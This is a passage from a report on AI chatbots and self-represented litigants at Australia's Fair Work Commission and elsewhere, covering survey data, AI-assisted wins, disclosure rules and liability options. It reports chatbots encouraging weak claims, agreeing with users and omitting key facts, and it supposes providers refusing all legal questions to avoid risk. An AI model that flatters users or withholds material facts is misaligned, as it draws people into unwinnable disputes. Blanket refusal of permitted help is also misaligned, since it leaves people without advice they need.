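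That 40% allows a rough check of Hatcher's claim that AI is the main cause of the growth in the Commission's workload. If the workload has grown by 70%, about 41% of today's cases are extra (70 out of every 170). If AI use is equally common across the Commission's work, AI could account for all of the growth only if almost none of its users would have applied without it. That is unlikely, because people contested dismissals before ChatGPT. For AI to be the main cause, about half of its users would have to be people who would not have applied without it. This is quite possible, but the survey does not prove it.

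The true share of users may be higher than 40%, since some people won't admit to using AI. Commission members saw signs of AI use in 50% to 75% of their recent cases, although those figures include cases where only the employer had used it.

The Commission's general manager, Murray Furlong, lists other pressures on its staff. They include large reviews of pay and working conditions, and about 1,400 rulings over two and a half years on whether particular claims could go ahead, which a 2020 court decision had made necessary. These pressures help explain why the Commission is struggling, but not why more people are applying.

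Pivot's research also explains how AI might bring in more claims. Chatbots give people a list of steps and an estimate of their chances, which makes applying less daunting. They also direct people who can't claim unfair dismissal towards a general protections claim, the type that Ba brought. A worker normally needs six months' service with a larger employer to claim unfair dismissal, but general protections claims have no such minimum.

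Directing people to general protections claims can be good or bad legal advice. If an employer dismissed a woman in her fourth month because she asked about unpaid overtime, this is the right claim for her, and she might never have heard of it without the chatbot. If the employer dismissed her for being late, the same suggestion gives her false hope and leaves her employer with legal costs. Either claim adds one to the Commission's total, so the caseload figures cannot show whether Vos is right that more cases mean more justice.

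### Two people who won

Gregory Baker had taught the same computing subject at Macquarie University as a casual employee since 2023. While discussing his career plans with ChatGPT, he learned that he might be able to use a new law to become a permanent part-time employee. The university refused his request, so he took the university to the Fair Work Commission without a lawyer and won in 2026.

Several details may explain why Baker got much more from AI than Ba did. He used a version of ChatGPT that cost US$200 a month, gave it his real emails and meeting records, and set up AI agents to check their own work, according to Information Age's *Macquarie IT lecturer wins Fair Work case using AI*. Monash Lens notes that his dispute was narrow and that he kept his argument to one teaching unit. The Commission is also easier for a layperson to use than a court. Silvapulle, Dieckmann and colleagues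 (2026), in *Hasta la vista, confidentiality*, point out that the result depended on the evidence, not on the documents AI produced.

AI still mattered, because Baker would not have known to ask without it. He says the case would never have happened if the law had barred him from using AI. But he says ChatGPT didn't mention that nobody had yet won under the new law, an omission that could have led a less fortunate user to waste a lot of time. He thinks many others use ChatGPT badly and waste the Commission's time, and he doesn't know the solution.

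The other win came in mid-2026, when the London law firm Garfield AI won a trial at Wandsworth County Court for Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant whose client had not paid her fees. She claimed £7,000 and paid Garfield about £400. The other side had a solicitor and a barrister. Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026) reports that AI drafted every document for the three-hour trial, including the witness statements.

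Garfield differs from a general chatbot in ways that would have mattered to Ba and Barron. The Solicitors Regulation Authority has licensed it since May 2025 and can act if its work is poor. It prepares a whole case for trial, while a chatbot answers whatever the user thinks to ask. It also hired a barrister to speak in court. Barron had to speak for himself and could not point the judge to the provisions he relied on, which a barrister would have looked for beforehand.

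A claim for unpaid fees is also well suited to software, since the main evidence is usually a contract, some invoices and proof that the work was done. The result is therefore good evidence that a regulated AI service can handle a simple claim cheaply, but much weaker evidence that it could handle a dispute over who destroyed a will.

Garfield could not operate the same way in NSW, because the state's ban on AI-generated evidence would cover the witness statements its system drafted for this trial.

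### The wins that nobody records

Published judgments are a poor guide to how often AI helps. Judges write about AI when a citation turns out to be false, but they have little reason to ask whether AI was used to write a clear and accurate document. Most successful users have no reason to mention it either. Baker's use of AI became widely known because he talked to journalists about it.

Suppose 100 workers use a chatbot to prepare their claims. Ten cite cases that do not exist. The other 90 file sensible applications, and most of them settle. The ten may appear in judgments and law firm newsletters, while the settlements leave no public record. There is also no public record of a person who asks a chatbot about suing, learns that she has missed the deadline and gives up.

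The survey of Commission applicants avoids part of this problem because it includes people whose AI use caused no trouble, but it still leaves out anyone who decided not to apply. Pivot described users ranging from "GenAI-assisted" applicants, who cross-check the answers and ask the tool to argue against their own case, to "GenAI-dependent" applicants, who tend to believe whatever sounds fluent and confident. The dependent users were more likely to bring weak claims and to expect too much money.

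This doesn't establish that relying on AI made their claims weak. Someone with a poor claim may be more willing to accept an encouraging answer, and someone in distress may have less energy to check it. A proper test would randomly give an AI tool to half of a group of people with similar disputes, then compare how both halves fared, including how much they recovered and how long it took. It would also have to count what their opponents spent.

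The Commission may soon have better data. Its forms for individual claims now ask everyone about their use of AI, so it could compare the results of people who used AI with the results of those who did not. The comparison would be imperfect because AI users may be younger or better educated, and some people will hide their use.

On present evidence, AI almost certainly helps more people to start a case. It probably benefits those who have real documents, a narrow claim and the habit of checking the AI's output. For people without these, it may well do more harm than good, by drawing them into disputes they cannot win or spoiling winnable claims.

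### Would warnings help?

The cheapest remedy is to tell people plainly how AI can go wrong. The Fair Work Commission did this in August 2026 with a guidance note, a web page and a short video, announced in *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026). Since 20 October, people who use AI to prepare a document must say so, check the document and confirm that any witness statement reflects their own knowledge and words. If they don't, the Commission may disregard the document, order costs or dismiss the case.

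People can ignore warnings, however, and a chatbot that agrees with them can easily be more persuasive than an official notice. On 19 August the Commission ordered a former ALDI store assistant to pay $1,230 towards the supermarket's costs. He had relied on AI to run an unfair dismissal claim that depended on whether he had worked there for six months, and he continued after two clear warnings, according to HRD's *Worker must pay ALDI's costs after running dismissal claim on AI* (2026).

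The rules are also hard to enforce. In *What does the FWC's new AI guidance mean?* (McNamara, 2026), the employment lawyer Michael Byrnes says some applicants flatly deny using AI when they obviously did. Two other lawyers, Michael Stutley and James Parkinson, noticed that one paragraph of the note lets people use AI to prepare a witness statement, while a later one tells them not to use it to create the factual content. A layperson who reads only the main requirements could miss the difference.

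Hall & Wilcox's more basic objection is that the note governs what people do after they have decided to apply, when AI has already had its greatest influence. The Commission's suggested prompts could reach people a little earlier. A useful prompt would ask the chatbot for the employer's best answer to the claim, as Pivot's more careful users already do.

### Tools that a court runs or a regulator approves

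A court could offer its own AI assistant, based on the court's rules and forms. Niall mentioned that Singapore's courts are working with the legal AI company Harvey on a tool for small claims, partly to help people without lawyers. Pivot recommended that the Fair Work Commission consider its own AI tool in the longer term, along with forms that stop more ineligible people from applying. The Commission is considering an AI voice agent to answer helpline calls and redirect people who have contacted the wrong body.

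Such a tool could explain a deadline reliably, but it presumably could not give legal advice or comment on a worker's own circumstances, because the Commission's staff may not. A worker could learn how to file a general protections claim without learning that hers is hopeless. If a tribunal's assistant did tell her, the tribunal would seem to have judged the case before hearing it. Stricter forms could instead stop someone from making a valid claim if she misunderstands a question about her start date.

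The Commission is already piloting a less ambitious scheme that relies on people. Staff contact the parties to suitable general protections disputes, ideally within 14 days and often before the employer has filed a response, to explain how these claims work and try to settle the dispute informally. Early results suggest that many cases can end quickly this way, but the scheme needs enough trained staff, which is hard to maintain on a shrinking budget.

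*New laws respond to FWC increased caseload* (Rose, 2026) explains that a bill introduced in June 2026 would let the Fair Work Commission decide some matters without a hearing and stop people who repeatedly make baseless claims from making more. The changes would save time, but a worker with a good claim and a bad AI draft would lose the chance to explain herself in person, which saved the defendant's arguments in *Wang v Moutidis*.

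Regulators could also approve private tools, as England's did with Garfield. Paul Philip, head of the Solicitors Regulation Authority, said regulators "cannot afford to pull up the drawbridge" on innovations with large public benefits. Australia would have to change its rules first, because they require a human lawyer to hold the practising certificate behind any regulated legal service. Approval is easiest for narrow services like debt recovery. People with more complicated problems would probably keep using free general chatbots, which no legal regulator has approved.

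### Who should pay when the advice is wrong?

Another option is to put duties on the companies that make general chatbots. Vos wants every legal system to explain clearly who is liable when AI causes harm. A company that had to compensate users for bad legal advice would have a strong reason to improve that advice.

A company would also have a strong reason to stop answering legal questions, since refusing them would avoid most of the risk. People with lawyers would hardly notice, but someone in the missing middle would lose the only help she had. Proving a loss would be difficult too. Ba would have to show that he had a good claim, that the chatbot had led him to file the list, and that he was not mainly to blame for ignoring the court's order.

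A duty to recommend a lawyer would be easier to meet but would achieve little. Chatbots already recommend one in most of the conversations Escher and colleagues tested, and Deysel ignored ChatGPT's advice to consult a lawyer or union. The advice is of little use to people who can't afford to follow it. A better duty would require a chatbot to ask about basic facts, such as when the job began and which documents the user has, before it recommends suing. Developers could test whether a chatbot does this before they release it, but a regulator would have to decide which facts matter in each type of dispute.

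More legal aid would address the shortage directly, and it need not provide a lawyer for every case. In a short appointment before someone files, a lawyer could explain whether they have a claim, which type it is and what evidence they need. AI could prepare the chronology beforehand so that the lawyer can spend the time on advice. Governments would have to pay for these appointments and raise the income limits to reach the missing middle. Some clients would ignore the advice, as the ALDI worker ignored his warnings, but a lawyer could have asked Ba to bring his 38 documents to the appointment.
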